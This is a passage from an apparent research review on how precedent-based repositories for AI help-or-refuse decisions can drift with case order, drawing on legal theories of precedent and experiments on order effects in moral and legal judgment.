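The same two reviewers, given the same two requests, therefore produce two helpful answers or two refusals depending on who decides first, even though both apply the model correctly. The a fortiori model would have the same effect, because each reviewer's reason already includes every factor on that reviewer's side.

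When the reviewers ignore each other, the user with the stronger claim to help is the one who doesn't get it. Following precedent removes this unfairness whichever case comes first, but the order determines whether both users gain or both lose.

The difference also affects later requests. Suppose a third user's request has p1, p2 and d1, and she also asks how to avoid leaving marks, which is a new factor against helping (d2). If B went first, the next reviewer must refuse, because d1 already ranks above everything in this user's favour. If A went first, the reviewer may help, or may refuse because of d2, which nobody has weighed yet.

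B's precedent has limits too, because an early decision has its full force only until someone raises a consideration it did not take into account. If another user can show a receipt for the lock, a reviewer may treat the receipt as a new factor and help her despite B's refusal.

### When order cannot matter

Order can change the outcome only when deciders disagree, as the padlock reviewers do. Suppose every decider has a preferred decision, meaning the outcome and reason she would give if there were no precedents. If all the preferred decisions are consistent with one another and with the cases already on file, the order in which cases arrive does not change the decisions.

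The proof relies on the fact that removing cases from a consistent collection cannot make it inconsistent. Every clash is between two decisions, and removing cases creates no new pairs. Now take the new cases in any order:

1. The file and the first decider's preferred decision both belong to the large collection that we assumed to be consistent. Together they are therefore consistent, so she may give that decision, and she does.
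2. The file now contains the original cases and one preferred decision. Adding the second decider's preferred decision still gives only a part of the same consistent collection, so he may give his as well.
3. The same reasoning applies to each later decider. At the end the file holds the original cases and everyone's preferred decisions, whatever the order.

Suppose instead that two deciders' preferred decisions are each compatible with the original file but clash with each other. The decision made first goes on file, and the second decider must change her outcome, change her reason, or overrule the first decision if she has the authority. Reversing the two cases would put the other decision on file, so a clash guarantees that some change of order alters what the repository stores.

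The order of decisions need not change both outcomes. Suppose reviewer C gets a padlock request with p1, d1 and d2, and would refuse because of d1, which conflicts with A's preferred decision. If A decides first, C can no longer refuse because of d1 alone, but she can still refuse because of d2, which A never weighed, so her user gets the same answer for a different reason. If C decides first, A has to refuse, so the order changes the outcome only for A's user.

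C could have avoided the clash by giving d1 and d2 together as her reason from the start. That reason is not present in A's case, so both reviewers could give their preferred decisions in either order. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) make the related point in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* that a court constrains later decisions less when it includes more factors in its reason. Maintainers can therefore reduce order effects by asking for narrow reasons, but a repository of narrow reasons settles fewer new cases. Narrower reasons would not have helped A and B, who had no other factors to add.

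The proof also assumes that earlier decisions don't change the deciders' preferences. If reading A's decision persuades B that published methods are harmless, her preference depends on the order of decisions, and the theorem no longer applies. The proof also requires deciders to check every case on file. A model that sees only three retrieved cases, as in Yao and colleagues' refund-desk study, may miss the one that its decision contradicts.

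### How following a precedent adds to it

A decider whose outcome is fixed by precedent may still choose which reason to cite. When A's precedent obliges B to help, B can cite p1, which adds nothing to the ranking. If she cites p2 instead, she ranks the user's claim of ownership (p2) above the risk of burglary (d1). From then on, reviewers must help a user whose request has only p2 and d1, although nobody has decided such a request.

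The legal philosopher Grant Lamond had already observed that courts can change the law by following a precedent as well as by distinguishing it. Horty and Bench-Capon agree but object to how he records the change. In Lamond's account, each court that follows a precedent adds to a list of facts that are not enough to defeat the precedent's reason.

Suppose one reviewer refuses because of d1 in a case with p1 and p2, and another does the same in a case with p3. All three factors are now on Lamond's list. But nobody has considered p2 and p3 together, and a later reviewer might reasonably find that the pair outweighs d1. Horty and Bench-Capon allow for this by ranking sets of factors instead of listing single ones.

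In Horty's model, a court may add to the existing ranking but not revise it, so as cases accumulate, deciders have less freedom in cases that combine familiar factors. A view that only the first decider held can last indefinitely, because her successors must decide consistently with it.

This matters for drift because the consistency check compares decisions only with one another, never with anyone's fresh judgment. Suppose the people in charge of the padlock repository would side with B on both requests, but A went first. The repository would pass every check while containing two answers they reject. The reason model at least rules out one route to drift, since it does not extend a decision to a new case merely because the two cases look similar.

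### A robot childminder

Canavotto and Horty proposed building a machine's norms in this way in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), in response to problems with two older approaches. Designers who write a machine's norms by hand have to foresee every way circumstances might matter. They avoid this work if the machine learns norms from data, but then it is unclear what the machine has learned, and people may not be able to understand its decisions.

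In a later talk with the same title, Canavotto (2023) described the alternative as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". The norms develop one decision at a time, different people can contribute, and nobody has to rule on a situation before it comes up. She suggested applying the approach to a robot childminder. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), a research seminar report, lists the philosopher Eric Pacuit as a third collaborator on the project.

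Jo and Jack's two decisions would already help such a robot somewhat. If Emma leaves her dinner again, the robot can let her stay up and explain that Jo ranked Emma's age above the dinner. That explanation is easier to check than a pattern in a trained model's weights.

The precedents would allow the robot to give either answer about the seven-year-old cousin. Its designers would have to decide whether it should then use its own judgment or ask a parent. If Jo and Jack disagree about cousins, whichever of them answers the phone first decides for both.

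Letting several people contribute therefore exposes the scheme to order effects. A single decider with consistent, stable views would never cause one. Horty nevertheless sees it as a strength of the common law that it combines the values of many individuals into one shared ranking. He claims only that this is a sensible way to combine them, not necessarily a uniquely optimal one. That caution is appropriate, because A and B would produce the opposite ranking if they decided in the reverse order. Majority votes would not depend on the sequence in this way, but research on judgment aggregation has shown that individually consistent people can vote for an inconsistent set of conclusions.

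Another hybrid method learns the weight of each reason. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) reports accuracy of at least 95% under "reasonable circumstances", and at least 80% even when the training data cover only a small share of all possible cases. The method also copes with noisy and inconsistent data. If such a method fits its weights to all the decided cases at once, early decisions get no special authority. But new data could then presumably shift the weights enough to reverse an answer that someone was relying on, which the reason model permits only by overruling.

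According to the Viennese research funder WWTF, a project led by Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis aims to translate large bodies of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use. The project also aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

### Who chooses the factors

Horty's definitions take the factors as given, but somebody has to identify them. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that judges rarely, if ever, refer to factors explicitly. To work out which considerations mattered in trade secrets law, researchers used legal treatises as well as court decisions. Vincent Aleven used 26 basic factors to analyse 147 trade secrets cases for a program that teaches law students to argue from precedent. The program taught them effectively, which suggests that the factors captured something real, but nobody had validated the approach against legal practice on a large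 scale.

Two competent analysts could also divide the same facts differently. Horty and Bench-Capon mention an employee who left her job. It may be enough to record that she left, or it may matter whether she resigned or her contract ended in some other way.

Such choices can create or remove an order effect. Suppose A's padlock is a cheap model for garden sheds, and B's is a model that pharmacies use on medicine cabinets. If the analyst records both risks as d1, the reviewers' decisions conflict and their order matters. If he records theft from sheds and theft of medicines as separate factors, B's reason is absent from A's case, so A can help and B can refuse, whichever decides first. The analyst's choice of factors therefore partly determines whether the reviewers count as disagreeing.

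The model also assumes that each factor always favours the same side. Horty and Bench-Capon discuss an example where hot weather favours going jogging and wet weather favours staying at home, but hot and wet weather together favour jogging. They treat "hot and wet" as a third factor. This works, but each such combination needs its own entry, and its weight cannot be inferred from precedents about heat or rain alone.

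A harder problem is that two of the lawyers in the University of Washington workshops might agree that it matters whether children play a company's games but disagree about which answer this favours. Someone has to decide which answer the factor favours before the reason model can use the lawyers' decisions, and a ranking of reasons does not record that choice.

Some features come in degrees. A store deciding whether to refund a game, for example, would have to choose a threshold for hours of play before it could treat "played a lot" as a factor. In the last chapter of his book, Horty extends the model to such features and finds that he has to refine the ranking of reasons.

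Deciders may also reason in stages. A reviewer might first conclude from several details that the user probably owns the lock, then weigh that conclusion, called an intermediate factor, against the risk of burglary. Trevor Bench-Capon argues that intermediate factors do not affect how precedents constrain later decisions. Canavotto and Horty disagree in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. If they are right, an early reviewer could bind later ones on who counts as an owner as well as on whether to help owners.

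The proof about order requires the original file to be consistent. Alison Chorley and Bench-Capon found that one theory rarely explains every case in a substantial collection, and a repository labelled by many crowd workers would probably contain clashes from the start. In Horty's version of the model for this situation, a new decision only has to avoid adding inconsistencies. Gabriel Broughton also points out that the standard model ignores differences in rank between courts, except when it comes to overruling.

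### Whether the constraint is real

Alexander and Sherwin argue that the Raz/Simpson conditions only appear to constrain judges, because for any rule that breaks the conditions, a judge can formulate an equivalent rule that meets them.

Jack could try this with the forbidden rule that girls may stay up. He first narrows Jo's rule to "Children aged nine or over may stay up, unless they are boys", which still lets Emma watch TV. He then adds a separate rule that girls under nine may stay up. Together, the two rules let every girl stay up and stop Max from using Jo's precedent, as the forbidden rule would have.

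Horty replies that a later decision must be consistent with the ranking of reasons in earlier ones, not with the wording of their rules. To refuse to let Max stay up, Jack therefore needs a reason that Jo has not already outranked. Max being a boy helps Jack only if it counts as such a reason. In the padlock example, rewording the rule would not let B refuse after A has helped, because A has already ranked the only factor against helping lower. The equivalence with the reason model also explains the form of the conditions, which let a court depart from an old rule without contradicting the ranking behind it.

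This is a good reply if the deciders cannot add to the list of factors. If Jack can declare that being a boy counts against staying up, his rewritten rule passes the reason model's test too. A determined judge can usually present some difference between two cases as a reason, so Alexander and Sherwin's suspicion seems at least partly justified for courts.

Some courts can also avoid a precedent by reading an earlier judge's reason more narrowly than she stated it. Reviewer A could claim that C refused because of d1 and d2 together, although she mentioned only d1, and he could then help his own user. If courts may do this freely, stated reasons constrain later decisions much less, and precedent works more like the a fortiori model. B's decision would still bind A even then, because B's reason was already as narrow as her case allowed.

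Unlike a legal system, a repository can have a closed list of factors. Its maintainers could require every decision to use only factors on the list, and could review proposed additions separately. Precedents would then be much harder to evade, but deciders would be bound by whatever the first decider happened to think, even when a new case has an unlisted feature that ought to matter. With an open list, a language model asked to justify a refusal could probably produce a plausible new factor for almost any request.

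## Models of accumulation: which cases arrive and what gets copied

In the reason model, order can change outcomes only when deciders disagree. When cases are decided by their similarity to stored ones, order can matter even if a single decider applies the same method every time.

### Copying the nearest case

This constructed example is much simpler than any real system. Every request has a place on a line from 0 (clearly allowed) to 1 (clearly refused), and the file starts with one case at each end. As at the refund desk, each new request takes the label of the nearest stored case and then joins the file. Four requests arrive, at 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85.

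| Request | Rising order | Falling order | Only the two original cases count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| 0.6 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.75 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.85 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

When requests arrive in rising order, each approval becomes the nearest stored case for the next request, and in falling order each refusal does. Order makes no difference if only the two original cases count, which is the idea behind using fixed anchor cases as a safeguard. A user who understood the method could deliberately get the request at 0.85 allowed by sending the other three first.

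The system's cut-off lies halfway between the highest approval and the lowest refusal. A request outside that gap changes nothing. A request inside it narrows the gap and moves the cut-off away from itself, so an approval raises the cut-off and a refusal lowers it. Early requests can move it furthest, because the gap is widest at the start and can only narrow. The first request can put the cut-off anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

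If requests arrive at random from all along the line, the upward and downward pushes balance out and the final cut-off averages 0.5 across many such repositories, but individual repositories end up far apart. A request that lands in a gap of width g shifts the cut-off by an amount uniformly distributed between −g/4 and g/4, which has a variance of g²/48. On average, g² then shrinks to 7/12 of its previous value. The variances of all the shifts add up to 1/20, so the final cut-off has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Two companies with the same starting file, method and mix of customers could end up with quite different policies.

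The cut-off also depends on which requests arrive. A request right next to the cut-off shifts it by almost a quarter of the gap, while one close to a stored case hardly moves it. If every request fell right next to the cut-off, with an equal chance of landing on either side, the shifts would be 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and the final cut-off would be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

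### Which disputes reach a decision

Courts receive many close cases, according to a model George Priest and Benjamin Klein published in 1984. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the model and reviews the evidence on it.

Priest and Klein also place disputes on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. Both sides know the standard, but each can only estimate where the dispute lies. Each side uses its estimate to work out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if

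P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of that chance, C is what a trial would cost both sides together, S is what settling would cost them, and J is the damages.

Suppose the damages are $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000 more than settling. They will go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points. The plaintiff thinks the dispute lies exactly on the standard, so she gives herself a 50% chance. The defendant's estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to him, so he puts her chance at 16%. She won't settle for less than $40,000 and he won't pay more than $26,000, so they go to trial.

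If both estimates were two standard deviations further in the defendant's favour, the plaintiff would put her chance of winning at about 2% and the defendant would put it at about 0.1%. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but the disagreement now hardly affects what they expect from a trial, so they settle. The disputes that reach trial therefore tend to be close. As both sides' estimates become more accurate, only the closest disputes go to trial, and plaintiffs win about half of them wherever the legal standard lies.

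According to Klerman and Lee, the general claim that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes is well supported. In one study of medical malpractice, 10% of claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without one. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, 82% of defendants who went to trial were guilty, compared with 37% of those who settled. Weaker claims were thus more likely to reach trial in the malpractice study, and stronger ones in the thirteenth-century prosecutions. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found little or no selection.

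The prediction that plaintiffs win half of trials has done worse, since nearly all studies find some other rate. Priest and Klein thought that about 99% of American disputes settled, which would mean that both sides predicted outcomes very accurately. A better estimate is about two thirds. Later models also allow one side to know more than the other. If defendants know how strong their cases are, those who expect to lose will tend to settle, and plaintiffs will win fewer of the remaining trials.

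Users of a chatbot don't pay damages or negotiate settlements, so neither the formula nor the 50% figure applies to a repository. But somebody still chooses which cases enter it. If developers ask people to decide only the requests on which a model is unsure, the file will consist mostly of close calls. It might then contain as many approvals as refusals whether the policy is lenient or strict, and anyone copying the nearest case from it would get the least predictable cut-off. A curator who picks clear examples for teaching would create the opposite problem, a file with few cases near the cut-off. The court studies found selection in both directions, so maintainers can't assume they know which way their own selection skews the file. They would have to check some of the requests that were left out.

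### Judges with leanings of their own

Priest and Klein hold the legal standard fixed, whereas Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, let judges change it. Some of their judges favour accident victims, some favour the people who caused the accidents, and some are unbiased, but all dislike making mistakes. Changing the law takes effort, so a judge does it only if she dislikes the existing rule enough. She changes it by distinguishing, which here means adding a new feature to the rule while respecting the old cut-off.

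Their example is an unleashed dog that bites someone. Two features matter, the dog's aggressiveness and how crowded the place is, each measured from 0 to 1. The owner should have used a leash if the two add up to at least 1. The first judge hears evidence only about aggressiveness. If she thinks wrongly blaming an owner is as bad as wrongly excusing one, she will hold owners liable when their dog's aggressiveness is at least 0.5. This rule gives the wrong answer in a quarter of all possible cases, such as a fierce dog in an empty forest.

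A later judge can also take crowding into account. An unbiased judge would hold owners of gentler dogs liable only where crowding is at least 0.75, and owners of fiercer dogs liable where it is at least 0.25. Mistakes then fall to one case in eight.

A judge who favours owners as strongly as possible would instead excuse every owner of a gentler dog, and every owner of a fiercer one where crowding is below 0.5. Mistakes stay at one in four, but now they all favour owners. If the first judge had held every owner liable, this later judge would have excused every owner, completely reversing the law without overruling any decision.

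Gennaioli and Shleifer nevertheless prove that distinguishing improves the law on average, as long as it takes judges little effort. They call this the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another".

The proof has two parts. Let A be the first judge's cut-off, and let L be the harm from mistakes if the later judge had written her own rule using aggressiveness alone. After she adds crowding to the existing rule, the harm is

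L × (A² + (1 − A)²)

The factor in brackets is 1/2 when A is 0.5 and reaches 1 only when A is 0 or 1. Both judges come from the same pool, so on average the later judge's own rule would have been no worse than the first judge's. Multiplying by a number below 1 therefore gives an improvement on average, although a particular pair of judges can make things worse.

Reaching the best possible rule of this kind is much harder. All the judges have to be unbiased, changing the law has to take little effort, and both kinds of mistake have to be equally harmful. Suppose needless precautions do society twice as much harm as missing precautions. An unbiased first judge will then set her cut-off at 2/3, the best choice for a rule about aggressiveness alone. The best rule using both features has a cut-off of 1/2, but later judges have to respect the 2/3. The law ends up worse, though no judge made an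 error, because evidence about dogs came up before evidence about places.

Some disagreement between judges helps in this model, because a judge who is happy with the existing rule may not bother to change it, and crowding might then never enter the law. If the judges disagree too strongly, the harm from biased rules outweighs the benefit of the extra feature.

### When large departures cost more

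Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), in *Stare Decisis*, start from Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, in which every permitted rule change takes a judge the same effort. They argue that the effort goes into convincing readers that a decision fits the precedents, which is harder the further it departs from them. They assume instead that doubling the size of a change quadruples the effort.

Take the period when courts consider only one feature. A judge who weighs this effort against her own preference will choose the cut-off

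(preferred cut-off + c × inherited cut-off) / (1 + c)

where c measures how costly it is to depart from precedent. If c is 3, a judge who inherits a cut-off of 0.5 and would prefer 0.9 will move it to 0.6. The next judge will move it a quarter of the way towards his own preference, and so on. Ten decisions later, the first judge's preference has a weight of only about 1.4% in the current cut-off. When a system copies the nearest case, by contrast, an early approval never loses its force.

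The cut-off never settles completely, but it stays closer to the judges' average preference than most judges' own preferences do. Once courts can also consider the second feature, the law moves step by step towards the ideal rule and eventually reaches it.

Fernandez and Ponzetto think the model fits how American courts came to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. For a long time, an injured person could generally sue only someone she had a contract with. Courts made exceptions in the late nineteenth century, and a 1916 decision against the car maker Buick built on them. Strict liability was still a minority view in 1944 and had prevailed by 1965. This is one well-chosen history, so it illustrates the model more than it tests it.

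They also apply the model to analogies between areas of law. In 1896 a New York court held a steamboat company liable to a passenger as an innkeeper would be, reasoning that a steamer was in effect a floating inn. If judges have to justify departures from precedents in both areas, each rule becomes more stable, but the two rules also move towards each other. For example, if the best cut-offs are 0.4 for one area and 0.8 for the other, the law might settle around 0.5 and 0.7. A repository that retrieves cases by similarity of wording could link two areas in this way without anyone deciding that they belong together.

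### Does the law get better?

In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, the law improves because distinguishing precedents brings in new information. They think overruling has no such benefit, since it only replaces one judge's preference with another's. Fernandez and Ponzetto think the law can improve without new information. In their model, small changes by many judges bring the law closer to the best available rule because each new decision retains part of what earlier judges thought.

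Fernandez and Ponzetto also argue that real judges can distinguish cases on grounds irrelevant to getting the answer right. American courts once made separate exceptions for soap, hair dye, dog food and fish food. If a judge may add an irrelevant feature but must respect the old cut-offs exactly, the judge can use the new feature only to move the law to one extreme, where everyone is liable or nobody is. Strongly biased judges would eventually do this, and their successors could not undo it. Since the law does not usually end up at such an extreme, they conclude that precedents cannot bind as rigidly as Gennaioli and Shleifer assume.

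Gennaioli and Shleifer answer that even a biased judge would rather use a relevant feature, because it lets her favour one side just as well while making fewer mistakes. They concede that this works only until the relevant features run out. In practice, judges must also know which features are relevant.

The two models also depend differently on the judges' average preference. In Fernandez and Ponzetto's model that average is right, so a cut-off that stays near it is a good one. If most judges leaned towards owners, the law would settle near that leaning. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, there would still be a gain from extra information even if judges shared that leaning, although the remaining mistakes would mostly favour owners.

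When an AI system fills a repository by itself, thousands of decisions by copies of one model are more like thousands of decisions by one judge, and the copies' leanings presumably don't cancel out. A varied group of human curators comes closer to what models of accumulation assume. An AI system could still gain by noticing a relevant feature that earlier decisions ignored.

A judge has to work harder to justify a bigger departure from precedent, but a language model can probably write a fluent defence of a large departure about as easily as of a small one. Maintainers who want gradual change would have to add that difficulty themselves, for example by requiring more human approvals for a decision that conflicts with more stored cases.

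### Path dependence

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the steps that led to it. Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, argues that stare decisis makes the common law path dependent in three ways:

- **Increasing returns:** each decision makes it more likely that the next will take a particular form, as the approvals do in the nearest-case example.
- **Evolution:** the law changes in bursts, but what it can change into depends on its history.
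- **Sequencing:** several people choose between competing options one after another, and the order of the choices affects the result.

The order of votes can matter even when nobody copies anyone else. Suppose three reviewers vote on whether a chatbot should refuse a type of legal question, give a general answer, or give a specific one. From best to worst, the first reviewer ranks the options refuse, general, specific. The second ranks them general, specific, refuse, and the third ranks them specific, refuse, general. In pairwise votes, refusing beats a general answer, a general answer beats a specific one, and a specific answer beats refusing, each by two votes to one. If the reviewers vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, whichever option they leave until last will win.

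A single model with stable preferences would not produce such a cycle, but a panel of curators could. The panel can avoid it by scoring all the options at once, as the crowd workers do in Feng and colleagues' method. Increasing returns are harder to avoid, because they require only that the repository keep past decisions and that later decisions tend to follow them.

Hathaway recommends that courts consider relaxing stare decisis where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. Repositories may need this more than courts do, because a losing party in court can often appeal, while a user who gets a bad refusal may close the window. *The Path Dependence of the Law* also argues that precedent may discourage judges from noticing changed conditions, because they have less need to justify a decision when the case looks familiar. If software copies a label to a new case automatically, nobody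 checks that case for such changes.

### The influence of the case at hand

Common-law judges make rules while deciding real disputes, which lawyers have traditionally considered an advantage. Schauer (2006) argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that the dispute may distort the rule more than it helps, because the rule covers many future cases and the one in front of the judge may not be typical of them.

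*Judges as Rulemakers* (Sherwin, 2006) sets out the psychology behind this argument. People overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind. They adjust too little from an initial figure or fact, and they describe a problem by its most striking aspect and overlook the rest. A judge also wants to be fair to the people in her courtroom, who are much more vivid to her than the people her rule will affect later.

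The effect grows over time because only some kinds of case come back. Suppose a store's refund rule gives the right answer to 990 of 1,000 customers, and the other ten complain. A manager who sees only complaints sees the rule fail ten times out of ten. She may loosen it to help those ten and create thirty new mistakes among customers she never hears from. Schauer worries that courts change good rules too readily for this reason. He also worries that a bad rule may survive because its answers are so clear that people settle their disputes and no court reconsiders it.

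Schauer recommends that courts decide early cases narrowly and announce a general rule only after they have seen more cases. He does not conclude that legislatures would do better, since striking events can mislead legislators too.

Sherwin agrees with most of this but thinks the common law partly corrects itself. A judge who has to look for precedents will read about other people's disputes before she decides. If the existing rule would give a bad result in her case, she is likely to find at least one case where it worked well. Sherwin does not believe that analogy is a special form of reasoning, but she thinks looking for analogies broadens the judge's view further.

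One of Sherwin's examples concerns a cave that runs under one person's land but has its entrance on another's. Earlier courts had given minerals to the owner of the land above, so a court might give that owner the cave as well. Sherwin argues that the analogy itself doesn't justify this decision, and that any justification has to come from a rule, such as that everything underground belongs to the surface owner because this is simple to apply. But searching for the analogy makes the judge think about minerals as well as caves. It also encourages the judge to make a modest rule, because a sweeping one would be harder to reconcile with all the earlier cases.

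Sherwin acknowledges that she has no data. Chen and Zhang's experiment provides a little, but it is not very encouraging because reading past cases clearly improved people's own decisions in only one of five groups. But the participants were judging single comments and posts, whereas Sherwin's claim is about judges who make rules for others.

Curators who write cases in advance have no one waiting for them to settle a dispute, so they should feel less of the pressure Schauer describes. They can also look at a hundred situations together before settling any of them, which a court cannot do. The pressure returns if they add cases mainly in response to complaints or news stories.

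For an AI system, Sherwin's correction depends on which cases the search returns. A judge who reads widely finds cases that differ from her own, but a program that retrieves the three most similar cases may find three that share the same unusual feature. A model that reads them could become more confident that the feature is typical. To prevent this, the program would also have to retrieve some ordinary cases that the existing rule handles well.

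## Experiments with people: order effects and shifting standards in judgment

Sherwin expects judges to make better rules if they look at other people's disputes before deciding their own. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this by giving people two cases in a row and reversing the order for half of them. The first case often changes the verdict on the second. Most proposed repositories would take their labels from people, so order effects could influence those labels before any AI system uses them.

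### Two trolley cases, in both orders

A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the case called Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, he can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but condemn pushing the man.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. According to a later summary by Schwitzgebel (2015), 73% of philosophers who saw a Push-type case first gave both cases the same moral rating, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first. People who have just condemned the push tend to condemn the switch too, but those who approve the switch first still condemn the push. The order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups.

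In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations.

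| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The average for Switch falls on opposite sides of the neutral point in the two orders, so a curator who turned these averages into labels would record flipping the switch as acceptable in one order and slightly wrong in the other.

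Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to remove the order effect. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Choosing expert curators and asking them to think carefully probably won't remove order effects, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

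The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. For example, one programme would certainly save 200 of 800 people, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the first problem they saw described the outcomes as deaths, compared with 32% when it described them as lives saved. The first wording also influenced answers to a second problem with the opposite wording. The person who writes up a case can therefore affect its label without changing the facts.

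### From verdicts to principles

If the order of cases changes only a verdict, it affects one stored label, but if it also changes the principle that people think explains the verdict, it can affect cases nobody has decided yet. Caputo's scheme and Horty's reason model both rely on the reasons people give for their decisions.

The philosophers in the 2012 study said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. People often use this doctrine to justify accepting Switch and rejecting Push. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of those who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

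The gap was wider when a second pair of cases was ordered to have the same effect. This pair was about moral luck, for example whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. When both pairs were ordered to make people treat the cases in each pair differently, 70% of the philosophers endorsed double effect, compared with 28% when both were ordered to make people treat them alike. All these philosophers had seen every case by the time they answered.

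Schwitzgebel interprets the results to mean that many philosophers reached a verdict for reasons they weren't aware of and then chose a principle that fitted it. If curators do the same, errors in a repository would be hard to find. Suppose a curator sees Push first, condemns both actions, and writes that it makes no difference whether a death is a means or a side effect. An auditor who checks her labels against her principle will find they agree. The principle will then guide decisions about cases she never saw.

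Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, objected that finding principles to fit our judgments about cases may be the right way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that people may arrive at the truth this way, but that their verdicts can't come from stable principles if their principles change with something they wouldn't consider relevant. This seems right as far as it goes. A curator can reasonably derive principles from cases, but if reversing the order of two cases would have given her a different principle, she has less reason to trust the one she has.

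However, the effect on principles did not replicate. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 points in the expected one, so it excluded the original 16-point effect under the new conditions. Unlike in the original study, half the participants were told to reflect, half saw Drop instead of Push, and the disaster problems came between the trolley cases and the question about principles. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original and did not already know of such research, which is too few to show whether the original effect holds. The effect of order on verdicts is therefore well supported, but its effect on principles remains uncertain.

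The cases people saw did affect the principles they endorsed. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that harming one person face to face to help several is morally better than doing so less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed double effect after seeing Push and 50% after seeing Drop, although the doctrine treats the two cases alike. This is a selection effect, with physical contact in one example changing support for a principle unrelated to it. If curators ask people to state principles, the vivid details of the sample cases may affect their answers as much as the order of the cases does.

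### Legal cases that push each other apart

Legal decision-makers rarely face anything like a trolley problem. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) used more realistic cases in five studies with 1,023 participants, almost all laypeople.

In the first study, 199 people imagined they were judges deciding whether a hospital patient could lawfully end his life on the premises so that his organs could save two others. In one case the patient had multiple sclerosis, and in the other he had long-term depression. 62% granted the multiple sclerosis application when it came first, but only 39% did when it followed the depression case. Large majorities refused the depression application in either order.

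The next studies produced a shift in the opposite direction. Participants acted as jurors in a case about three starving sailors on a lifeboat. In one version, the crew drew lots and killed the captain, who had lost. In the other, the captain and the mate killed the apprentice in his sleep. People judged the apprentice's killing more harshly after considering the lottery. In one study of 300 people, 71% of those who saw only the apprentice case voted guilty, compared with 92% of those who had first decided the lottery case. The more sympathetic case did not make people more lenient about the next one, so a wish to appear consistent can't explain this result.

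Perhaps the lottery case reminded people that the sailors had a fairer option. Troop and Lagnado tested this by having a prosecutor point out that option. Guilty verdicts rose only to 75%, not a significant change. A more colourful speech about a real shipwreck did not produce the effect either. Deciding a contrasting case may affect people more than hearing about one, but the experiments do not establish why.

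An earlier review, *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011), suggested a simpler pattern, in which order affects only judgments of actions that people normally accept. The multiple sclerosis case fits this pattern but the apprentice case does not, so curators can't assume that order affects only the permissive labels in their repository.

Shuffling the cases for each rater only partly solves the problem. In Switch, the multiple sclerosis case and the apprentice case, people were harsher when the case came second, and shuffling averages these harsher judgments with the others. Across both orders, about 50% of participants granted the multiple sclerosis application, compared with 62% when they had seen no other case. Measuring drift requires a baseline of how people judge a case afresh, so a maintainer needs raters who have not just judged a related one.

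A juror who has considered the lottery may understand the apprentice's case better than one who hasn't, if drawing lots would have been fairer. A fresh judgment is therefore not necessarily a better one. The maintainer has to decide whether to record first impressions or comparative judgments, and should at least say so if the repository mixes the two. Asking raters whether an earlier case influenced them is unlikely to help much, since 61% of those in the second study said it hadn't.

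### When serious cases become rare

A curator's standard can also depend on the mix of cases she sees. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a series of items and made one kind rarer as the series went on. In one experiment, people started calling purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. In another, they judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening as threatening faces became rare.

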